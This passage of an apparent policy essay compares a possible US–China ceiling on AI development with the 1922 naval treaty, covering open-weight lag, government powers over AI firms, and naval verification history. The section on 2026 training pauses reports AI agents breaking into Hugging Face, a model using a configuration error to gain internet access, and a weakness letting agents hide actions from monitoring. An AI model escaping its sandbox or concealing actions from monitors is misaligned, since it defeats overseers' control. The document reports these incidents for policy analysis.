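| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156.2 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 155.1 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) | April 2026 | 150.2 |
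| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 149.9 |

xAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China also belong on any list of developers at or near the frontier in 2026. The scores go out of date within months, and the margins of error are wide enough that the order within each country means little. The concentration in two countries is clearer. Ferguson calls France's Mistral the only real European AI company and notes that its best model ranked 114th on one leaderboard. Google DeepMind is a partial exception to the national labels, since it has an American owner but its headquarters are in London.

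### How far behind the followers are

Followers are the hardest group to count because anyone can download an open-weight model. Most estimates therefore measure how long the best open-weight models take to match closed ones. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that since January the lag had averaged four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. An earlier Epoch AI estimate had put the average at three months.

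In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 only got as far as a model almost seven months older.

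AISI's lag shrank while Epoch's grew, but the results are compatible because they tested different skills and compared different periods. Both estimates could be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because the outside companies that host open models for private tests sometimes run them badly. AISI also thinks its own tests slightly underestimate what open-weight models can do.

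A four-month lag also does not mean that followers will match today's best model in four months. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one widely used index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). The best closed model by then scored 60. AISI similarly says that its results do not predict whether or when open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models showed in April 2026.

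### Would two governments be enough?

The parties to a treaty are governments, which weakens the objection that AI has too many actors to reach an agreement. If each developer had to sign, a dozen companies would form 66 pairs, and some would probably refuse. Private shipyards held the contracts for Britain's four new battlecruisers in 1921, but they were not asked to sign the naval treaty. Two governments have jurisdiction over nearly all the frontier AI developers, so an AI agreement could begin with those two, fewer than the number of naval powers that had to agree. Maurer and Maurer think that balancing the demands of several great powers in one negotiation is extremely difficult, and in this respect an AI agreement would be easier. Starting with two governments does assume that each can make its companies obey, which is a separate condition.

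An agreement that bound China would also bind many of the followers, because Chinese developers made the leading open-weight models in Epoch's 2026 figures and both of the recent ones that AISI tested. The four-month lag is therefore a poor guide to how soon a country outside the agreement could reach the frontier by itself. Mistral's position suggests that such a country would need considerably longer.

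Published weights are the exception, because a country with no frontier developer can download a model, remove its safeguards and train it further, and no government can recall the copies. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with the older closed models it resembled. If two governments signed a ceiling agreement but let their companies keep publishing weights, outsiders would soon have models close to the ceiling. The agreement would need an equivalent of Article XVIII, which stopped navies from transferring their ships to other navies, but it could not affect models already published.

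Outsiders could also train their own models. Suppose the agreement bans runs above 10^27 operations, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. After two years, a capability that once took 10^27 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^26, close to the ten-week run on 50,000 chips in the earlier example. After three years it would take about 3.7 × 10^25. The rate is an assumption, but Epoch's table shows how much less compute a follower can need. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026 after training with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier with about eleven times as much compute, though Epoch labels its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative. Kimi's total is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, so a limit set only in compute could miss a follower that had nearly caught up.

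Followers might catch up more slowly under a ceiling, because they learn from the leaders' published methods and can train on their models' outputs, and the leaders would supply somewhat less of both if they stopped advancing. But a ceiling would also give a rich outsider a reason to try to catch up, since it could overtake two rivals that had promised to go no further. A two-state ceiling might hold for a few years without other signatories, but it is unlikely to last as long as the Washington system did. After those few years, the two governments would have to bring in the strongest followers, deny them chips, or raise the ceiling.

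An outsider clause would make the last option orderly, but it would have to work faster than the naval version. Three months of consultation was a short delay when a battleship took years to build, but it is most of the lag that Epoch measured in AI. The two governments could agree in advance how far the ceiling would rise if an outsider passed a stated level, much as the 1930 treaty fixed a proportionate increase for the other parties.

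Countries behind the two leaders are less of a threat to a warning agreement, because the leaders would keep training and could stay ahead. The agreement would lose value only as a larger share of large training runs took place in countries with no duty to declare them. The two governments could invite those countries to join one at a time.

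## Whether governments can bind those who build

Two governments could begin an AI agreement by themselves, but only if each can make its own companies comply. The governments of 1922 had little trouble with this, because they had ordered the ships they were giving up. AI developers build with private money and sell to anyone who pays, so a government that signs an AI agreement is promising to stop projects that belong to private companies.

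### Owners, customers and lawmakers

A government can control a weapon by owning it, by being its only customer, or by having legal power over its maker. A government that owns the weapon can retire it, and one that is the only customer can cancel the order, in which case the maker will stop because nobody else will pay. If the maker has other customers, or enough money to carry on alone, the government needs legal power.

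In 1922 the navies owned every capital ship in service, but private companies owned some of the shipyards. Of the fifteen American capital ships still unfinished in late 1921, private companies were building nine and the navy's own yards six. Using private yards made little practical difference, since a company had no use for an unfinished battleship once the navy stopped paying.

| Form of control | Capital ships in 1922 | Frontier AI models in 2026 |
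|---|---|---|
| Owning the product | Navies owned every ship in service | Developers own the models, and anyone can copy the open-weight ones |
| Being the only customer | Only navies bought them | Governments are a few customers among millions |
| Legal power over the maker | Needed mainly for foreign orders | Needed for almost everything |

### How a signature stopped a ship

The Admiralty suspended the contracts for its four battlecruisers on 18 November 1921, six days after Hughes's speech and about three weeks after placing them. It cancelled them in February 1922. The builders were John Brown, Fairfield, Beardmore and Swan Hunter, and none had laid a keel. When Britain ordered the two new battleships that the treaty allowed, the work went to other private companies, Armstrong Whitworth and Cammell Laird.

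The American ships were much further along. Hughes told the conference that the United States had spent more than $330 million on the fifteen. The battleship *Washington* was about three-quarters complete at a private yard in New Jersey when the navy stopped work on 8 February 1922, two days after the signing. The treaty did not come into force until August 1923, but the navy could stop work on its own ship before then. It sank the hull in weapons tests in November 1924.

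Finished ships took more work to disable. The official text, the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), lists what a navy had to remove or destroy before a ship counted as unfit for war: the guns, the revolving parts of the turrets, the fire-control instruments, the ammunition, the torpedoes and the wireless sets. The navy also had to remove either the conning tower and side armour or the main engines.

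Cancelling a warship saved the government money. It had to pay the builder for work already done, but it no longer had to pay to finish and run the ship. A government that forbids a private training run does not save money this way, and the developer may demand compensation for chips it can no longer use as planned.

When a government cancelled its own orders, private yards could still build warships for foreign customers. Britain therefore also passed the Treaties of Washington Act of 1922, which made it illegal to build a warship in Britain without a licence from the Admiralty.

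### Ships for other countries

Four articles of the treaty dealt with warships that one country built for, or passed to, another. Article XV banned building oversized ships for countries outside the treaty, but did not limit how many ships a yard could build for them. Article XVI required signatories to give notice of foreign orders, including the dates of the contract and the keel-laying, and the ship's displacement and main dimensions.

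Article XVII barred a signatory at war from taking over a warship that its yards were building for another country. Britain had done this in August 1914, when it seized two battleships that Turkey had ordered. Without the rule, a navy could have escaped its limit by having friendly countries order ships and then seizing them when war came. Article XVIII banned signatories from passing warships to any other navy, including another signatory's.

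Article XVI would be the easiest of these to adapt to AI. Data-centre companies rent chips to foreign developers, and a government could report any contract big enough for a large training run as soon as the customer signed it. Governments have already found such rentals hard to control. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an interim rule that the US Commerce Department issued that month because Chinese developers had been renting restricted chips through data centres in other countries.

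### The American order of June 2026

The American government showed in June 2026 how quickly it can stop a company from selling a model. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order applied anywhere in the world and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company switched off both models for everyone.

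Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable is a version of it with extra safeguards for public use. The government said a trusted partner had found a way around those safeguards. Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

The models were offline for 18 days. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) reported that the White House had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners.

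The episode is weaker evidence that the government could enforce a ceiling. Lutnick restricted who could use two finished models but did not forbid Anthropic from training another. His legal basis was also open to doubt. Export law controls the release of technology to foreigners, but a person who uses a model on the developer's servers receives its answers, not its weights. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggested that the answers might sometimes count as controlled technology. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, however, the letter targeted the models and never mentioned particular answers. Rozenshtein also called the letter "standardless". Commerce's head of export controls told lawmakers that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reported.

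### Other American powers

The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concluded that robust federal oversight "would almost certainly require new legislation". It also listed existing laws that could provide some oversight. One of the most promising is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

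President Biden's executive order used the Defense Production Act to make AI companies report on their training activities, safety tests and model weights, according to Lawfare. President Trump later rescinded the order, but it is still a useful precedent, because an American government would mostly need reports of this kind from its companies under a warning agreement. The act needs regular renewal, though, and the extension in force when Lawfare was writing in February 2026 ran only through September.

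A government can also use such powers to loosen a company's restrictions. In early 2026 the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic redesign its product's safety features. When the company refused, the government declared it a supply-chain risk, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

Several bills before Congress would go further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover training, but it is poorly suited to enforcing a treaty limit on training. A run could exceed the limit without posing any imminent danger, and the Secretary would then have no grounds to stop it.

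Anthropic's own draft bill is narrower. It would let the Commerce Department block a model's release or use only if it persuaded a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

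The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, comes closest to a domestic ceiling. Companies would need federal permission to develop advanced models, and some offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). The bill also calls for international agreements to stop others from building superintelligence. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

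### Powers in Europe, New York and China

Laws elsewhere also apply mainly to models that companies offer to the public. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and require its provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

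A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. This resembles a declaration under a warning agreement. But the Act does not cover purely military systems or most research before a model goes on the market, so the Commission could not forbid a developer from training a model kept for internal use.

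New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act gives the state information about frontier developers but no power to cap what they train.

China's published rules have a similar gap. Since August 2023, companies have needed a security assessment and an official filing for generative AI services that could influence public opinion, but the rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. The state's practical power is much wider. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the share offering of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. In July 2021, they ordered app stores to remove Didi's ride-hailing app, days after the company listed its shares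 in New York. A government that can do this to its largest companies could almost certainly stop a training run it knew about.

### Voluntary promises

The Trump administration has mostly relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 the president and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported the next day. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing any problems.

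The accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Its four layers also do not limit how capable a model may become. They could still help a future agreement, since auditors who already know a company's systems could check its declarations, but a rival government would have to trust auditors chosen by the company.

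Companies can also withdraw their promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped that commitment when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The naval powers showed the same kind of conditional restraint in 1921. A company that will not stop alone may still accept a law that also stops its competitors.

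### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026 after their models caused security incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (the later stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

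On 20 September OpenAI found that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and it again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its closed environments and repaired the flaws they found. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that models now practise on stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet.

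Outsiders had only a partial view of the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

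The pauses show that a frontier developer can stop training at short notice and survive, though OpenAI wrote in August that its security work had come at "great cost" and delayed its research. They are poor evidence that companies would observe a ceiling voluntarily, because OpenAI stopped to repair its own security, chose when to restart, and asked nothing of its rivals. Under a ceiling, a company would have to stay stopped even after it believed its model was safe.

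### Would a treaty bind only the Americans?

Some critics oppose an AI treaty because they think it would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, first published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that American companies would obey a treaty, "more or less", because courts would enforce it, while China's leaders would make sure that their own companies did not. They add that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain if the United States slowed down while China sped up. They would rather deny China the chips and manufacturing tools it needs and have the United States develop AI as fast as possible.

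An American company that broke an AI law might face a prosecutor, a whistleblower and a hostile congressional committee, while a Chinese company that broke one with the Party's approval would face none of these. But the Party could also use its power over companies to enforce an agreement, so cheating is not inevitable. Its choice would depend on what China's leaders stood to gain and on their chance of being caught, which depends on what outsiders can observe.

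American obedience is also less automatic than the argument implies. Dodge and Hochberg themselves complain that export controls leak, citing a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. In the Anthropic case, the government imposed a strict order by letter and withdrew it by another less than three weeks later. An administration that wanted to tolerate cheating could choose not to enforce the law, so China would have reason to worry about American compliance too.

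Dodge and Hochberg's historical examples are Germany under the Versailles treaty and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The victors of 1918 imposed the Versailles limits on a defeated country, which had little reason to want them to last. Dodge and Hochberg also say that the other powers knew about the German violations and did nothing. In that case the failure was in the response, which a treaty can plan in advance. For instance, an American law could suspend the limits on American companies as soon as the president certified that China had broken its own. The later naval treaties similarly released the other parties when one invoked an escape clause.

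A release clause would help only if the United States discovered the violation in time, and Dodge and Hochberg's case is strongest on this point. Under a ceiling, a secret Chinese training run could produce a model that law-abiding American companies had given up the chance to build. A warning agreement would carry less of this risk because the American companies would still be training models.

Private ownership makes an agreement slower to put into effect, but it does not prevent a government from committing itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers private chemical plants and requires each party to pass laws that bind its companies. The United States ratified it in April 1997 and took another eighteen months to pass the law. By contrast, the American navy stopped work on the battleship *Washington* within two days of the signing of the 1922 naval treaty. Congress would have to legislate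 before the United States agreed to an AI ceiling. Otherwise, the president would be promising restraint from companies that he might have no legal power to stop.

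## Why battleships could be limited without inspectors

Governments needed to know whether their rivals were obeying the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936, but the treaties did not provide for shipyard inspections. Navies instead monitored each other unilaterally, through attachés, spies and newspapers, and could compare their findings with figures that the treaties required each government to supply. These methods were good at revealing whether a rival was building a battleship, but much worse at revealing how heavy it was.

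### What an outsider could see

A battleship usually became public knowledge before construction began, because the navy had to ask the legislature for money, often over several annual budgets. The yard then built the hull on a slip, a sloping berth at the water's edge. Few slips were long enough for a capital ship. The hull normally stood there in the open for a year or more before its launch, which was a public ceremony in most countries. It then spent many more months afloat beside a quay while cranes installed the turrets and guns, and finally it went to sea for speed trials. The 1922 treaty allowed Britain two new battleships. Armstrong Whitworth laid the keel of one of them, the *Nelson*, in December 1922 and launched the hull in September 1925. The ship joined the fleet in 1927.

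The building holiday made violations even easier to detect. Any new capital ship on a Japanese or American slip was a violation, so observers didn't have to measure anything.

### Attachés, budgets and declarations

Each navy posted officers to its embassies as attachés to report on the host country's fleet. *Blinded by the Rising Sun?* (Pyke, 2016), a history thesis at the University of Calgary, uses the reports of the American attachés in Tokyo to reconstruct what they knew. The naval budgets that the government submitted to Japan's parliament, the Diet, were among their best sources. In 1937, an American list of Japan's warships compiled from budgets alone was almost entirely correct.

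The attachés also toured the naval yards. At Sasebo, which mostly built destroyers and other light ships, a Japanese officer talked so freely in December 1923 that the American attaché suspected a trick. During a visit in 1929 the attaché got close enough to the *Haguro*, a new heavy cruiser, to correct the US Navy's drawings of its class. In 1936 the Americans learned by listening to radio traffic from the modernised battleship *Nagato*'s speed trials that it could make 25 knots, not the 23.5 they had assumed. The US Navy then raised the speed it required of its next battleships to 27 knots.

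Japan could refuse the yard visits, so they were not purely unilateral. After February 1931 the Americans did not inspect Sasebo again for almost five years. By then the Japanese officers who opposed naval limits had won control of policy, and the attaché complained that he had learned nothing of value. In 1937 his hosts kept him away from the slips and the dry docks. Budgets, press reports and radio intercepts required no invitation, though a government could falsify its budget and censor its press.

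The treaties also required governments to declare what they were building. Under the 1922 treaty (UK Foreign Office text), each power had to report a replacement ship's displacement and main dimensions before building and again on completion. The 1936 treaty (text on the naval history site NavWeaps) required much more, including engine power, designed speed and the number and calibre of the guns. If a government changed the design before laying the keel, it had to send the new particulars and wait another four months. Every January it also had to report any important alterations to existing ships. A government could lie in all of these declarations, but a false one would give an attaché a specific claim to disprove.

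### Coe and Vaynman's model

Two political scientists, Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain with a formal model why some weapons need inspectors and others do not. State A does the monitoring, and state B might arm. They bargain over some dispute in a long series of short periods, and until B has armed, each period goes like this:

1. A either takes costly action against B, such as war or an arms build-up of its own, or offers B a settlement for that period.
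2. B decides whether to admit A's monitors, and then accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to spend money on arming.
4. The spending may succeed, in which case everyone learns at once that B has a new weapon. If it does not succeed, A may still detect the attempt.

Under an arms control deal, B promises not to arm and A offers it better terms in return. If A catches B cheating, the two go back to what they would have done without a deal. B will keep a deal that has no inspections if

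δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much a benefit in the next period is worth compared with the same benefit now | 0.95 |
| λ | The chance that one period of spending gives B the weapon | 0.05 |
| τ | The chance that A, by unilateral monitoring alone, detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded | 0.5 |
| S | The surplus, meaning what the two states together gain from having a deal | 4 |
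| k | What one period of arming costs B | 0.1 |
| G | How much better off B is with the weapon than if A catches and punishes it | 3 |

The left side is what B risks by cheating. S is the largest reward A could offer for compliance, since A would refuse to give up more than the deal is worth to it. B loses that reward if the attempt succeeds, because A then sees the weapon, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. The chance of losing it is λ + τ(1 − λ). The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the chance of gaining G minus the cost of trying.

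With the example values, the left side is 0.95 × (0.05 + 0.475) × 4 = 1.995, and the right side is −0.1 + 0.1425 = 0.0425, so the deal holds easily. These values do not describe any real navy, and S is set by hand at 4. Coe and Vaynman derive S in their online appendix from what the two states would do without a deal. With the other values in the table, that would put S closer to 1 than to 4. The left side would then be about 0.5, and the deal would still hold.

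These values make cheating so unattractive that the deal would hold without monitoring. Monitoring starts to matter when the weapon is quicker to build and worth more to the cheater.

| Weapon | λ | G | τ | Left side | Right side | Does the deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to build | 0.05 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.995 | 0.0425 | Yes |
| Slow to build | 0.05 | 3 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.0425 | Yes |
| Quick and valuable | 0.3 | 12 | 0.5 | 2.47 | 3.32 | No |
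| Quick and valuable | 0.3 | 12 | 0.9 | 3.53 | 3.32 | Yes |

For the quicker weapon, A must detect an attempt with a probability of at least about 0.82 in each period. A slower project gives A more chances to notice it. If B keeps trying, the probability that it gets the weapon before A detects the attempt is λ/[λ + τ(1 − λ)]. With τ at 0.5, this probability is about 10 per cent for the slower weapon and 46 per cent for the quicker one. A battleship under construction for four years was close to the slower case, because one good look at the slip in that time would expose it.

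If unilateral monitoring is too weak, B can admit inspectors, which raises τ. But inspectors may see things that would help A win a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman illustrate this danger with Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected him, and the United States was trying to overthrow him, so he had reason to obstruct inspectors even after he had no weapons left to hide. Inspections must therefore reveal enough to reassure A, but not so much that A would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

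Careful design can let inspections detect cheating while revealing little else. In talks on the 1987 missile treaty, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The final plan included a sensor at one Soviet factory that could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections exposed nothing except cheating, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

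### Ships, armies and aircraft between the wars

The interwar powers limited their large warships but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to monitoring, quoting the governments' own papers. In 1921 a British official wrote that the Admiralty would soon hear "from one source or another" if someone was building a battleship. A French delegate at Washington observed that it was hard to lay a keel without the whole world knowing. In 1932 the Admiralty thought inspections "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships and the size of their guns. It admitted spies could miss a small excess of tonnage but was confident they would notice a large one.

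The naval treaties had no inspections, but the declarations of 1922 and 1936 were a mild form of cooperative monitoring under Coe and Vaynman's definition, which includes a state's reports about its own forces. Coe and Vaynman nevertheless write that the treaties made no provision for cooperative monitoring. The declarations revealed few secrets, which is probably why nobody objected to them.

Armies and air forces were harder to observe from outside. A country with conscription could call up trained men within weeks, and the British noted that conscription gave the French air force a huge supply of skilled mechanics. Factories that made airliners could also make bombers, and outsiders could not easily tell how many they would produce in a war. Checking limits on either would have required inspectors inside barracks and factories. The Allies had sent inspectors into Germany under the Versailles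 treaty. Coe and Vaynman infer from British and French papers that this supervision worked, which is a little generous, because Germany evaded the ban on its air force by training pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors could not go.

Britain did not want inspectors at home. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that they might discover how far stocks of war material had fallen, to a level that was tolerable only while other countries did not know about it. The American government similarly did not want Japan to examine its weak defences in the Philippines. A state could have such weaknesses to hide even if it complied fully with every limit.

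### The Disarmament Conference of 1932 to 1934

About sixty countries met in Geneva in February 1932 under the League of Nations to negotiate limits on armies, navies and air forces together. Germany demanded the same rights as the other powers. France feared a German attack and wanted guarantees first, including regular inspections. In March 1933 Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, proposed a limit on the number of soldiers for each country in Europe, with 200,000 for Germany and the same for France, not counting French troops overseas.

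Inspections were meant to reassure France about Germany, but they troubled the British cabinet for a reason beyond ordinary military secrecy. Under the Locarno treaty of 1925, Britain had promised to help France if Germany attacked. In June 1933, ministers discussed what would happen if inspectors exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France would learn that Britain had little to send. The promise would lose its value, and the French might become alarmed.

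Coe and Vaynman conclude that British resistance to inspections "scuttled" the attempts at general disarmament. That seems too strong for 1933. On 14 October, the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, presented a plan for several years of international supervision before the heavily armed powers disarmed. Germany left the conference the same day. Hitler's government wanted to rearm, and an earlier British concession on inspections probably would not have kept Germany in the conference for long. The conference petered out in mid-1934. The British papers are good evidence that governments saw the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, but weaker evidence that this danger alone decided the outcome.

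### Why weight was hard to see

A floating ship weighs as much as the water it pushes aside, so an observer can estimate its displacement from the size of the hull below the waterline. For example, a hypothetical battleship might be 700 feet long and 105 feet wide, with a draught (the depth of hull below the water) of 28 feet. If the submerged hull fills 60 per cent of a box with those dimensions, it displaces 1,234,800 cubic feet of water. A ton of seawater takes up about 35 cubic feet, so the ship displaces about 35,300 tons.

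An attaché with a good photograph could estimate a battleship's length and perhaps its beam, but not its draught, which was under water. One more foot of draught would add over 1,200 tons to the displacement. Draught also changed with the amount of fuel aboard, which standard displacement left out, so even an accurate reading would not have settled whether the ship was legal unless the observer also knew how full the tanks were.

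Japan exploited this with the four cruisers of the *Mogami* class. It had used up its treaty allowance of heavy cruisers, so it announced the ships as light cruisers of 8,500 tons with fifteen 6.1-inch guns. According to Pyke, the naval staff secretly required a design that could quickly be refitted with 8-inch guns if Japan left the treaties. The architects could not fit all this into 8,500 tons, and their first design was about 1,000 tons over. Pyke gives the finished *Mogami*'s "normal" displacement as 11,169 tons, which includes some fuel, so the excess over the declared figure was smaller than it looks.

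American observers believed the official weight, partly because the ships had visible structural problems. During the *Mogami*'s trials in 1935, welds failed and the hull bent so badly that two turrets could not turn properly. News of this spread, and foreign writers took the class for flimsy light cruisers. In April 1940 the American attaché in Tokyo correctly reported that Japan had fitted the ships with 8-inch guns, which was legal by then because the treaties had lapsed. The US Navy's ordnance bureau rejected the report, arguing that the ships could not carry the weight. The Americans learned the ships' real size only after the Battle of Midway in 1942, from photographs of the wrecked *Mikuma*.

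Some ships came out overweight without any intent to deceive. The experimental cruiser *Yūbari*, which Japan laid down in 1922, was 419 tons heavier than its designers had intended, and Pyke notes that all the signatories struggled to build a good cruiser within 10,000 tons. Italy exceeded the limit on purpose with its *Zara* class, whose four ships came out at roughly 11,300 to 11,700 tons. British officers in effect inspected one of them, the *Gorizia*, and confirmed the excess in 1936, but only because an explosion had forced it into dry dock at Gibraltar.

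Monitoring did not deter this kind of cheating. The treaties survived it because an extra thousand tons or so on a cruiser made little difference to the balance between navies (in the model's terms, G was small). The same percentage excess would have mattered more on battleships. Japan's total of 315,000 tons allowed nine ships of 35,000 tons, and a 10 per cent excess on each would have added 31,500 tons, nearly the weight of another battleship.

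### The *Yamato*

Japan's most elaborate concealment, that of the battleship *Yamato*, began as the treaties were ending. The navy accepted the final design in July 1936, while the Washington limits were still in force, but did not lay the keel until 1937. The ship displaced 64,000 tons and carried nine 18.1-inch guns, the largest ever mounted on a warship.

The Japanese navy hid part of the cost of the *Yamato* and its sister ship, the *Musashi*, by budgeting for destroyers it did not intend to build, and it gave their guns a false official calibre of about 16 inches. At Kure, guards and tall fences surrounded the slip where the *Yamato* was being built, and the railway covered the harbour-side windows of passing trains. At Nagasaki, the builders of the *Musashi* hung huge curtains around the yard and put up a two-storey warehouse to block the view from the American consulate.

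Foreign navies found out about the *Yamato* and *Musashi* even though Japan tried to hide them. In January 1938, about two months after the *Yamato*'s keel-laying, the American attaché reported that Japan was building two battleships of considerably more than 35,000 tons, according to an essay on NavWeaps. The British, French and German attachés guessed 45,000 tons, while the Soviet attaché thought the ships would barely exceed 35,000. A year later, a British officer at Nagasaki used the welding lights behind the screens to estimate that the *Musashi* was more than 720 feet long, compared with its actual length of 839 feet.

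The Americans took years to correct their estimate of the *Yamato*'s weight. In October 1942, with the ship already at sea, US naval intelligence put it at 35,000 tons with 16-inch guns. An aerial photograph in February 1944 led American ship designers to estimate at least 60,000 tons and 18-inch guns, but they then argued that such a ship would be impractical. An intelligence bulletin that August still gave 40,000 tons. This fits poorly with Coe and Vaynman's assumption that a state that has successfully armed will want to use its new strength in bargaining, so everyone will learn of it at once. Japan kept the guns secret and so gained no bargaining power from them.

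Secrecy also produced false alarms. In October 1939 the American attaché reported that Japan was building eight capital ships, when it was building two. By 1941 supposedly reliable sources had described a nonexistent class of Japanese cruisers, of about 17,000 tons with 11-inch guns, and a British informant had supplied a sketch. Pyke attributes the American order for six large *Alaska*-class cruisers to such reports, and Japan then planned large cruisers in reply. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their main model, but they acknowledge that frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state might be punished even if it had complied.

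The *Yamato* was a harder test than the treaties faced, because Japan no longer had to declare its ships and had closed its yards to visitors. Japan's rivals still knew early enough to respond. Britain, France and the United States raised their own limit to 45,000 tons in 1938 because Japan refused to give assurances, although they did not know what the new ships weighed. A correct estimate would have shown them that the new limit was still far too low to match the *Yamato*.

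The limits in the 1936 treaty were harder to check than those in the 1922 treaty. During the building holiday, the main question had been whether a rival was building any capital ships at all. The 1936 treaty dropped the totals and limited only the size and guns of each ship, which outsiders could judge least well. Its long lists of particulars were meant to make up for that. An AI ceiling would also depend on measurement, whereas a warning agreement would depend mainly on detection.

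## What outsiders can observe of AI development

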